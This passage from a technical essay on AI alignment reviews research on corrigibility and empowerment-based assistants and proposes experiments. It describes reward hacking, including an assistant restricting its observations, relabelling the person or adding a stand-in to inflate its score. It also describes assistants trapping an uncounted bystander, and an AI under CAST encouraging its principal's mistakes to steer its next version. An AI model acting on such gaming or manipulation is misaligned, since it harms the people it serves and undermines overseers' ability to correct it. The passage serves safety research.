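Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values as a whole, because it is simpler and because an AI that was only nearly corrigible might report its own flaws in time for people to fix them. But he told Doom Debates that he doesn't know how to define corrigibility mathematically. He trusts people to spot bad behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusts an equation, so he would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples.

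*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) had already proposed a research programme of this kind. (Potham also co-wrote the work on goal-attainment power.) The programme includes training on examples and on feedback from people and AI systems. It also includes rewarding a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility while it interacts with simulated principals. The paper refers to Harms's 2024 work for this measure. Because that formula has been withdrawn, this part of the programme needs a new measure.

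Potham and Harms also plan to compare ways for a model to store its understanding of the principal. The model could keep it in a long conversation, a written prompt, its own weights, a learned vector attached to each input, an external memory, or some combination. They would test each method for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation. In every case, somebody has already designated the principal. The methods could help a model remember what the principal wants, but they don't determine whether a later individual is still the same person. Several also create a record that somebody else might alter. Potham and Harms leave systems with more than one principal for later, and their paper reports no results.

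Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that testing and repair will produce lasting corrigibility. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find the leaks, but they need a theory of waves, rust and wear to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm ten years later. An AI's concept of its principal could similarly pick out the right person in every test, then change after years of research and self-improvement. Cora reports such a change, but without a good theory, developers couldn't tell whether they had trained an AI to report it too or only to pass their tests. Harms credits Gillen with helping to persuade him that, without much better theory, developers would soon run out of flaws they could see.

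One of Gillen's examples involves another hypothetical person. An AI might learn to seek the approval of an overseer it imagines, and this could work well at first. If the imagined overseer stays simple while the AI becomes more intelligent, the AI will easily win arguments against them. If the AI consults the overseer only on matters where the overseer knows more, it will eventually stop consulting them. If the overseer is imagined in great detail, the AI would know their blind spots and could avoid only the misdeeds they would notice. Gillen takes these examples from human psychology to illustrate how a motive can fail, and doesn't predict that an AI will have this one.

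Gillen also sees a problem even when the AI has identified the right principal. Under CAST, the AI and the principal would work together on the AI's next version. If the AI prefers a change the principal doesn't want, it has a strong incentive to allow or encourage certain mistakes by the principal. CAST relies on the AI's aversion to manipulation to prevent this, but Harms has no satisfactory definition of manipulation. Such a mistake could affect how the next version recognises its principal, and that version might then take corrections from somebody else.

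## What experiments with empowering assistants have tested

Harms found the fault in his formula on paper. Other researchers have trained assistants on measures of empowerment and tested them, first in simple games and later in a coding tool that people tried out. The assistants often helped, though in one study they took options away from a person whose empowerment wasn't part of their objective. As far as the published accounts show, the researchers always decided who the person was and what counted as that person's actions, and the assistants had no way to change either.

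### Assistants in simulated games

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained assistants to increase the number of choices open to another agent. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe this measure as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. But a count of reachable rooms, for example, is the same whether the agent walks to them or is carried there. Yang and colleagues raise this objection against a related group of measures. They also note that earlier studies of this kind had either one assistant with one simulated user, or bystanders who were the user's opponents, so it was always obvious whom to help.

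*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes two tests of its contrastive estimator, which learns from experience how much a person's actions reveal about the future. The first test used the grid of movable blocks from Du and colleagues' study. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended up about as good. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

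The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" was a program that had learned by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
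| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Cramped Room, an assistant that tried to work out what the cook wanted did worse than one that moved at random. In Coordination Ring, the empowering assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This fits its objective well, because following the human's lead made the human's onion matter more, but a cook in a hurry might have preferred help with the other pot.

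The training data labelled which actions were the human's, and no move in either game could change the labels. The paper assumes a single human, but says its method can equally be seen as maximising the empowerment of "all exogenous agents", meaning everyone who acts from outside the assistant. The two descriptions cover the same actions when one human is in the kitchen, but not when there is a second outsider. Only the total would then count, as with a composite agent, so the assistant would do as well by giving one outsider 3 bits and the other none as by giving each 1.5 bits. The second outsider might also be a delivery robot or another company's software. If the assistant could start new programs, the designers would have to say whether those were outsiders too. The paper says that the method is easy to adapt to a single chosen person, and warns practitioners to choose that person carefully.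 It adds that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that *minimises* somebody's empowerment.

The paper warns that an assistant might hack its reward by restricting its own observations. This risk arises because the method assumes that the human and the assistant share the same view of the world. In an invented example, a sign shows which of two platforms a train will stop at, and a passenger always presses the matching one of two buttons, neither of which is connected to anything. An assistant that sees the sign can predict the press, so it learns nothing new from the press about where the train will stop, and its reward is 0 bits. If the assistant looks away from the sign, both buttons seem equally likely, and the train still stops at the platform that matches the press. Knowing the press then doubles the probability that the assistant gives to the right platform,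 so its reward rises to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, even though the passenger still controls nothing. The cooks in Overcooked couldn't restrict their observations in this way, but a robot that points its own camera could.

### A key and a locked door

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham first reported how an agent trained on their measure of goal-attainment power behaved. One robot and one simulated human share a small grid. The human's goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot doesn't know this and treats every open square as a possible goal.

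In the first of two training phases, the robot learned a model of how the human would behave for each possible goal. In the second, it kept this model fixed while it learned to estimate and increase the human's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

In the last step, the robot moves out of the doorway, although it had no separate reward for being polite. Suppose the human can reach six squares on one side of the door and ten on the other. Ignoring the discount, their power is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits with the door locked and $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits with it open. A robot standing in the doorway blocks the human just as the lock did, so the human gains the extra 1.4 bits only when the robot leaves.

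Heitzig and Potham call this a proof of concept. The result is a sequence of moves in one grid, and they didn't score it against a rival assistant. They kept both the human and the list of goals fixed. Because they separated the phases, the robot couldn't raise its score by changing the behaviour model, a protection that a system learning continuously might not have. There was only one human, so the experiment didn't test their rule for combining people's scores, and the incentive to leave people out couldn't appear. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper adds theory and leaves larger experiments to a companion paper. They say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments are crucially needed.

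### When helping one person traps another

Disempower-Grid, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, adds a bystander to the user and the assistant. All three share a 5-by-5 board with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest path to their own goals, and when either reaches a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes and is rewarded for the user's empowerment but not the bystander's.

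To estimate empowerment, the software tries each of an agent's possible first moves many times, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and measures how much the agent's final square reveals about its first move. Because the assistant also moves at random in these trials, the score depends on where the assistant has put the boxes and captures little of how it would respond to the person next. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over a whole game is lower than with an assistant that always acts at random.

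They generated 100 boards for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared the empowerment objective with one that infers the user's goal and helps with that:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
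| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for assistants more capable than those in the first two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowering assistant gains less from freezing them. If this is right, the low figure of 27% depends on that assumption, and a designer who replaced it with a more realistic model of the bystander might lose the benefit.

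The assistants did harm in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stayed on the goal for the rest of the game. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third case, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there, because the user's goal never appeared in that square. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

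The rates apply to these boards and shouldn't be read as estimates for homes or offices. The program that generates the boards is designed to place boxes around the user, so the assistant always has something to do, and a five-by-five board leaves little room for anyone to keep out of the way.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 boards, where an agent had to collect a key before entering its goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander on 106 of them. On those boards, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the user collected significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight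 but acknowledge that their method doesn't determine what the weights should be. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander can take, which seems unrealistic in a crowd.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to an experiment on the scored population. The researchers, not the assistant, expanded the list from one person to two, and that change alone affected what happened to the second person on about half of the boards. It also suggests how an AI might treat someone it had stopped counting. The assistant treated the uncounted bystander as an object that was sometimes in the way and sometimes not worth freeing, though it never targeted them.

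### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants, which often suggest a long block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop when there was a decision to make.

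Their method, called Empower, starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then reads what came before the cut and estimates how likely each continuation is, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability, the method picks the largest length $i$ for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

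The assistant then trains to produce exactly that much of the program. The threshold $\eta$ is in bits, so the chosen text has a probability above $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose the next six tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of the whole continuation falls to 0.91 after three tokens, 0.55 after four, 0.27 after five and 0.05 after six. With $\eta = 0.32$, the cutoff is about 0.80 and the assistant learns to write three tokens. With $\eta = 4$, the cutoff is 1/16 and it learns to write five.

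Predictable text has a low upper limit on mutual information, so typing it gives a person little empowerment, and the assistant may as well type it for them. But a high limit doesn't guarantee high empowerment, since an unpredictable token may not matter much. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name may be very hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with simulated programmers. A larger language model played the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion, add up to ten tokens, or declare the program finished. The same model had written the solutions that the assistant trained on, so the "human" text came from a machine throughout. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems the pair solved, compared with the best of several alternatives, such as assistants trained to write a fixed number of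 tokens:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, though its lead in the fifth is about as large as the statistical error. The acceptance rate was a poor guide to how much suggestions helped. When the programmer and assistant were both Llama models, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, against 32% from Empower, but solved only 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant.

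Ellis and colleagues also used a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A correct program earns $0.999^{0.1r + 0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of tokens the programmer had to read and $w$ the number they had to write. A programmer who reads 200 tokens and writes 300 would score about 0.84. Empower came first on this measure too. Both measures track whether the pair completed a set task with little effort from the programmer, not whether the programmer could have made a different program if they had wanted one.

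Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was Empower, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the other assistant.

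Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, and Empower's were roughly half as long. People may have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less. The study can't separate this from any benefit of stopping at the right places, because the comparison assistant hadn't been trained to make fewer or shorter suggestions. The simulations in the Gemma results table used a threshold of $\eta = 0.32$, but the main study used $\eta = 4$ because participants in a pilot study preferred it. That setting gives a cutoff of 1/16, which lets the assistant train on text that continues through three even choices between two options. The version people tried was therefore much less strict about leaving decisions to them than the simulated version.

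The user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that whether people like an assistant is weak evidence of whether it empowers them.

### If the programmer becomes more predictable

Empower leaves a decision to the programmer when a language model can't predict what they will choose. Suppose a programmer uses two database designs equally often. Each has a probability of 0.5, which is below the stricter cutoff of 0.80, so the assistant stops and waits. If the programmer starts using the first design nine times in ten, and the model learns this, the assistant will write it for them. The choice may matter as much as before, but the rule measures only how predictable it is, so the assistant fills it in just as it would a closing bracket.

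Small changes in predictability can greatly change how much the assistant writes. The stricter rule covers four tokens if each has a probability of 0.95, and 22 if each has a probability of 0.99.

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to copy text they had chosen in advance and did not reward it for what the programmer did next, so it had no incentive to make people predictable. A company that kept retraining such an assistant on its customers' code could create a loop, even without intending to. Programmers accept the assistant's usual way of doing things, their programs become more alike and easier for the next model to predict, and the next assistant writes more of them.

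Retraining could also move the agent boundary. Ellis and colleagues clearly treat the suggestion as the assistant's action, and accepting it and typing the next token as the programmer's. A finished program doesn't record this division, so if the company trained on finished programs, the estimator would treat accepted suggestions as the programmer's own writing, including the assistant's habits. The assistant would then seem very good at predicting what programmers want to write.

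As with any habit, the programmer's effective empowerment would fall while their channel capacity stayed the same. To detect the loop, a designer could regularly ask some programmers to work without the assistant and check whether their choices had narrowed.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited search found no experiment from 2026 in which an assistant could change the agent boundary or the scored population. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment, and one agent built a house in the survival game Crafter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, also from 2026, includes "altruistic" agents, but the designer chooses which agent each one serves.

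The closest theoretical work, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), models an adviser whose messages affect how much of a person's behaviour follows its advice. The adviser seeks approval, not empowerment. In one worked example, its best strategy includes building up the person's reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds, but not when they last fifteen. A test of an empowering assistant would therefore need games of several lengths, because a short one might miss this behaviour.

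A very small gridworld would be enough for a first test. It needs a person, a stand-in and an assistant. The person starts in a closed square, with a door to one other square. The stand-in is a simple program in the middle of a room shaped like a plus sign, so it can stay put or step to any of four squares. The assistant starts in the middle of a second room of the same shape, with a button on each of the four outer squares. It can press one button per game, and then returns to the middle. The buttons do the following:

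- open the person's door
- move the label "person" to the stand-in
- add the stand-in to the scored population
- make the estimator count the assistant's moves as the person's, and the assistant's position as part of the outcome

This world is deterministic, so an agent's one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in one step. The table gives the score in bits after each choice, for an objective that uses the sum, the average or Heitzig and Potham's $P$ with $\xi = 1$. The last column comes from a copy of the original calculation that the assistant can't affect.

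| What the assistant does | Sum | Average | $P$ | Real person's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the label to the stand-in | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Adds the stand-in | 2.32 | 1.16 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Counts its own moves as the person's | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

Only one button helps the person, but under each of the three rules, at least two others score higher. Goal-attainment power gives the same figures if every square is a possible goal, nobody makes mistakes and the discount is ignored, so the result wouldn't depend on the choice of measure. The choice might matter in less tidy worlds. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, channel capacity and a measure of how much can be learned about the person's goal from the outcome ranked the same state best only 57.8% of the time.

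This experiment would only be useful for assistants that learn, since the table already shows what a perfect planner would do. An assistant that trains by trial and error might never discover the label button, or might settle on opening the door because that was rewarded first. The experimenters would have to make sure it had tried every button before they could conclude anything from its not pressing the others. They could also train it with the other three buttons disconnected, connect them afterwards, and see whether it kept opening the door. Running the same world with only the door button working would show whether the assistant had learned to help at all.

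Varying the distance to the label button would give a sharper prediction. Suppose a game lasts 50 steps, the door button is one step away and the label button is at the end of a corridor. Opening the door scores 1 bit for each of the remaining 49 steps. Moving the label scores 2.32 bits per step but starts later, so it gives a higher total only if the button is at most 28 steps away. An assistant that switched to the door at about that distance would be responding to the score. If it opened the door at every distance, it would have learned something else.

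Yang and colleagues' software would be a reasonable place to build this. Its estimator already runs through a list of two agents, the user and the bystander, and that list could be made part of the environment, where the assistant could change it. In a harder version, the software would recognise the person with a detector trained on pictures in which the person always wears a red hat. There would be no label button, but the assistant could pick up the hat.

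## Ways of identifying the person and protecting the measure

A detector that looks for a red hat fails because the hat isn't what makes somebody the person. A better detector would look for something that an assistant can't move to a different object. Researchers have proposed several tests for finding agents, mostly without empowerment in mind. An empowerment objective could use one to identify the person, but only if the test handles composite agents, stand-ins and altered goals.

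### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton et al., 2022) treats agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't qualify, since it would sit there even if the pipe were wider.

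In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with 90% probability and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters changed the ice so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, a mouse that knew this would choose left. But if they made finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ended up, it would stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse wants to be in a particular square only as a means to the cheese.

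The full method repeats such experiments for every pair of variables in a causal model, changing how one variable works and checking whether the other responds while everything else is held fixed. A variable that responds because of its effects downstream is a decision, and a variable that decisions respond to for its own sake is a utility. The method then groups linked decisions and utilities into agents. *Discovering Agents* proves that this gives the right answer under five assumptions.

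A person and an AI who want the same thing break one of those assumptions. In an assistance game, a human and a robot have the same utility, but the human knows their own preferences and the robot has to infer them from what the human does. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to fix it, perhaps by considering what each decision-maker can remember. For now, the method is most likely to merge a person with an AI that serves them perfectly. An assistant that maximises unweighted empowerment has a different utility from the person, so the method might keep the two apart. An assistant that learns the person's goals and weights them accordingly comes closer to sharing the person's utility.

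The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the method labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision instead. For example, if a log records finished messages but no keystrokes, the method will label the messages as decisions, including the parts that software wrote.

The test can also miss people who have no influence. If the AI ignores the switch in the ten-press example, changing what the machine does gives the person no reason to press differently, so the test doesn't distinguish them from the rock. An experimenter could identify the person by making the AI obey in some trials, which the method allows. But an AI that studied only the existing arrangement might stop counting the people it had disempowered most.

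Stand-ins pass the test easily. A copy of a person adapts when its actions have different effects, and so does a simple program that replans when someone rewires its switches. The test does offer some protection against stand-ins that the AI controls. *Discovering Agents* says that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Similarly, if a stand-in changes its behaviour only when the AI rewrites it, the system that adapts includes the AI. Designers could require a candidate to adapt while the AI is switched off, but this would also exclude a person who needs the AI to communicate.

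If an AI alters someone's goals, the method finds the new ones. The method may be more useful for examining the AI. *Discovering Agents* discusses a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model learned from past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the predicted clicks, and so the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which suggests that the influence is directed at a goal.

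Designers could run the same test on an empowering assistant by making a simulated person easier to persuade and seeing whether the assistant began arguing against the home with two rooms. A positive result wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good teacher also adapts to how pupils change their minds, and Byrnes doubts that manipulation has a precise boundary. But it would help designers identify which behavior to examine more closely.

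### Boundaries from statistical independence

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. For somebody who knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside. If $i$ is the inside, $e$ the outside and $b$ the blanket, then

$$I(i; e \mid b) = 0.$$

A person's Markov blanket would consist roughly of their senses and muscles, since the world affects the brain through the senses and the brain affects the world through the muscles. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions Markov blankets as one way to make an agent's boundary precise, and cites work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

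The equation usually has more than one solution. In the switch example, the person's intention causes the presses, the presses influence the AI's setting, and the setting causes the outcome. Both the presses and the AI's setting separate the intention from the outcome. Statistical independence therefore allows a boundary at the switch, which limits the score to 10 bits, or one on the far side of the AI, which puts the presses inside the boundary and produces a composite agent.

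Shared memories cause a different problem. Suppose an AI tells a person a random number from one to eight, and the next day both remember it but neither mentions it. The person's present senses and muscles carry no information about the number, so even after conditioning on them, the person's memory and the AI's share 3 bits of information. Under a strict test, there is then no boundary between the person and the AI. Conditioning on everything that has passed between them would solve this, but it would require a complete record of their contact.

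A simulated person has a Markov blanket made of the simulation's inputs and outputs, and even a stone has one at its surface, so the test needs another criterion to exclude stand-ins. For altered goals, the test suggests a partial rule that the AI may affect the brain only through the senses. This would forbid the AI to rewire somebody's brain without their knowledge, but it would also forbid a useful brain implant and allow any kind of persuasion.

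### Predictable ends and unpredictable means

Abram Demski's *Vingean agency* (2022) describes an observer, Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. Bob can't predict what Alice will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as any plan he could think of. He therefore understands her entirely through her goals. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

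Suppose someone walks to a café three blocks east and three blocks north. They can take any of 20 shortest routes. An observer who knows only the destination has $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of uncertainty about the route and none about where the walk will end. This difference makes the walker look like an agent. But the difference disappears if the observer knows the walker's habits well enough to predict the route too.

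Demski recognises that this kind of agency vanishes once Bob becomes smarter than Alice. One commenter didn't see why that was a problem, since density explains why a balloon rises and remains a useful concept even if somebody could calculate the path of every molecule. Demski worries that theories of agency often assume an observer who can predict everything, and so lose an important part of the subject. He suggests that we can still take a less informed view when it is convenient. For example, he understands how ants find the food in his house, but usually thinks of them as simply finding it.

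For an empowerment objective, the observer would be the AI, which should get better at predicting the person over time. If the AI used its own predictions to recognise agents, it might stop counting people as agents, and so stop scoring them, as those predictions improved. Designers could prevent this by using a fixed, less capable observer, but the AI could then build a stand-in to suit that observer. For example, a program that picks one of the 20 routes at random and always ends at the café would score as well as the walker.

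A composite agent would also pass, since an AI's help can make the agent's actions harder to predict and their outcome more certain. Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that an AI could brainwash him into wanting as many paperclips as possible. If he then carried out a clever plan to make them, he would still be a Vingean agent.

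### Choosing a frame of reference

These difficulties have a common source if Abel and colleagues are right that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that somebody has to make a choice before applying each of these four conditions.

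The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick someone is using may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A similar choice arises over what counts as having a goal, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were 20 degrees. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule does. Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work.

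*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. It proposes three levels of information processing and says genuine agency appears only at the highest. But even an objective test for agency wouldn't identify the intended person, because the AI and any sophisticated stand-in might pass it too.

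Designers can pick a frame for practical reasons without resolving this dispute, as long as the AI can't change it. Abel and colleagues mention choosing the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. This would be risky for an empowerment objective, because if a person delegates nearly everything to an AI, treating the two as one agent may well give the best predictions.

### Plasticity and the limit on influence

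The original empowerment formula suits an agent that decides on a whole sequence of actions in advance. As *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts, Capdepuy extended it in 2011 to agents that respond to what they observe along the way. This version uses directed information, which measures influence in one direction. If an agent acts and then observes in each of $n$ steps, the information from its actions $A$ to its observations $O$ is

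$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. In the other direction,

$$I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

The hooked arrow shows that an observation can affect only later actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use these quantities to define

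$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}), \qquad \mathfrak{P} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n}).$$

Empowerment $\mathfrak{E}$ is a maximum over a set of possible agents, and plasticity $\mathfrak{P}$ is one over a set of possible environments. For one particular agent in one particular environment, there is nothing to maximise. Abel and colleagues also extend the definitions to different periods for actions and observations, so one could ask how much this morning's conversation affected this afternoon's choices.

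For a particular agent and environment, the two directions add up to the ordinary mutual information between all the actions and all the observations. That total can't exceed what either sequence can carry, so

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} = I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) \le n \min\{\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|, \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|\},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations at each step. (The printed theorem measures a period from step $a$ to step $b$ as $b-a$. Since the period includes both ends, it has $b-a+1$ steps, and the version above counts them all.)

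Suppose a person presses left or right ten times, and an AI shows one of two messages after each press. The person's empowerment and plasticity can add up to at most 10 bits. If the person presses at random and each message repeats the press, the person has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If instead the messages are random and each press after the first copies the previous message, the person has 9 bits of plasticity, which leaves at most 1 bit for empowerment.

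A person far below the limit can gain both plasticity and empowerment. According to Sensorimotor AI, Abel said in a talk about the paper that an agent has to give up one for the other only near the limit. The limit also applies to only one pair of periods at a time, so someone can spend one year learning and the next using what they learned. In the discussion, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a caregiver is an agent who tries to maximise someone else's empowerment over a long time. Children start with high plasticity and little empowerment, and the balance gradually reverses. An AI that looked only a few steps ahead might neglect this early stage, because a person has less influence while learning.

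Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This test wouldn't identify the person, because a program that reacts to one signal and sends another would also pass. So would the rest of the world, because the paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The mathematics is the same for both sides, so somebody has to specify which side is the person and where the line between them runs.

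The equality offers a way to measure an AI's influence. If the AI is the only thing a person observes, the person's plasticity equals the AI's empowerment over them. Designers could limit this empowerment, but the limit would block honest warnings as well as lies. They would also need to separate influence from prediction, and Abel was cautious in the talk about treating directed information as causation.

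### Fixing the people and their channels in advance

Designers can't safely rely on any of these tests to identify the intended person, so they may prefer to name the people and their action channels themselves. They could keep the list where the AI can't edit it. In the gridworld with four buttons, this safeguard would disconnect the three buttons that change who or what the estimator counts.

The list constrains only what the formula refers to. If a keyboard is listed as someone's action channel, an AI with a robotic finger can still press the keys. If a person is listed, a detector still has to recognise them, and it may mistake a stand-in for that person. The designers therefore have to protect the keyboard and the detector as well as the list.

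A fixed channel may also exclude the one a person actually uses. If somebody lost the use of their hands and switched to voice control, an estimator that measured only hand movements would put their empowerment at 0 bits, and the AI would have no reason to keep the voice control working. The same would happen with a prosthesis or a freely chosen change of body.

Somebody must be able to amend the list, and the AI might try to influence them. Designers could remove this incentive by adjusting the AI's score at each amendment to keep its expected total the same. But the AI would then gain nothing by suggesting a prosthesis that would greatly help the person.

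### Varying the person's actions while the AI's policy stays fixed

A fixed list of people doesn't establish whether they control anything. The calculation can test this by varying a person's actions under the AI's actual policy. In the ten-press example, this method distinguished an obedient AI from one that ignores the switch.

The score then depends on the AI's policy, which the AI chooses using the score. Heitzig and Potham avoid this circularity by assuming a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, so a planner can work backwards from the end. A system that learns continuously has no such end point. It might have to score its present policy, improve it and score it again, with no guarantee that the process will settle.

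Experimenters could catch an AI that predicts the presses instead of obeying them by reversing each press with a probability of 5% without telling it. About 40% of sessions would then contain at least one reversed press, and the chance of at least one in ten sessions would be 99.4%. An AI that acted on its predictions would set the wrong outcome when a press was reversed. However, about one press in twenty wouldn't be what the person wanted, which is acceptable in a game but not in a car.

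This safeguard deals with composite agents only if the behaviour model describes the person alone. It may fail for stand-ins, because their actions can vary in the same way as a person's, and for altered goals, because someone whose goals the AI has changed may still control every outcome.

### Planning for the AI to fail

A person who has a lot of influence through an obedient AI may lose all of it if the AI breaks down. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI's world model include some chance, at each step, that the AI stops acting, either temporarily or permanently. This should discourage policies that make people too dependent on the AI, but Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the idea.

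In the ten-press example, suppose the AI can install a direct connection between the switch and the machine. The connection takes up some of the machine's capacity, so the person has 9 bits while the AI works instead of 10. If the AI fails, the person keeps 6 bits with the connection and has 0 without it. The table gives the average number of bits, depending on how much of the future comes after a failure:

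| Share of the future after the AI has failed | No direct connection | With a direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| One seventh | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Half | 5 | 7.5 |
| All of it | 0 | 6 |

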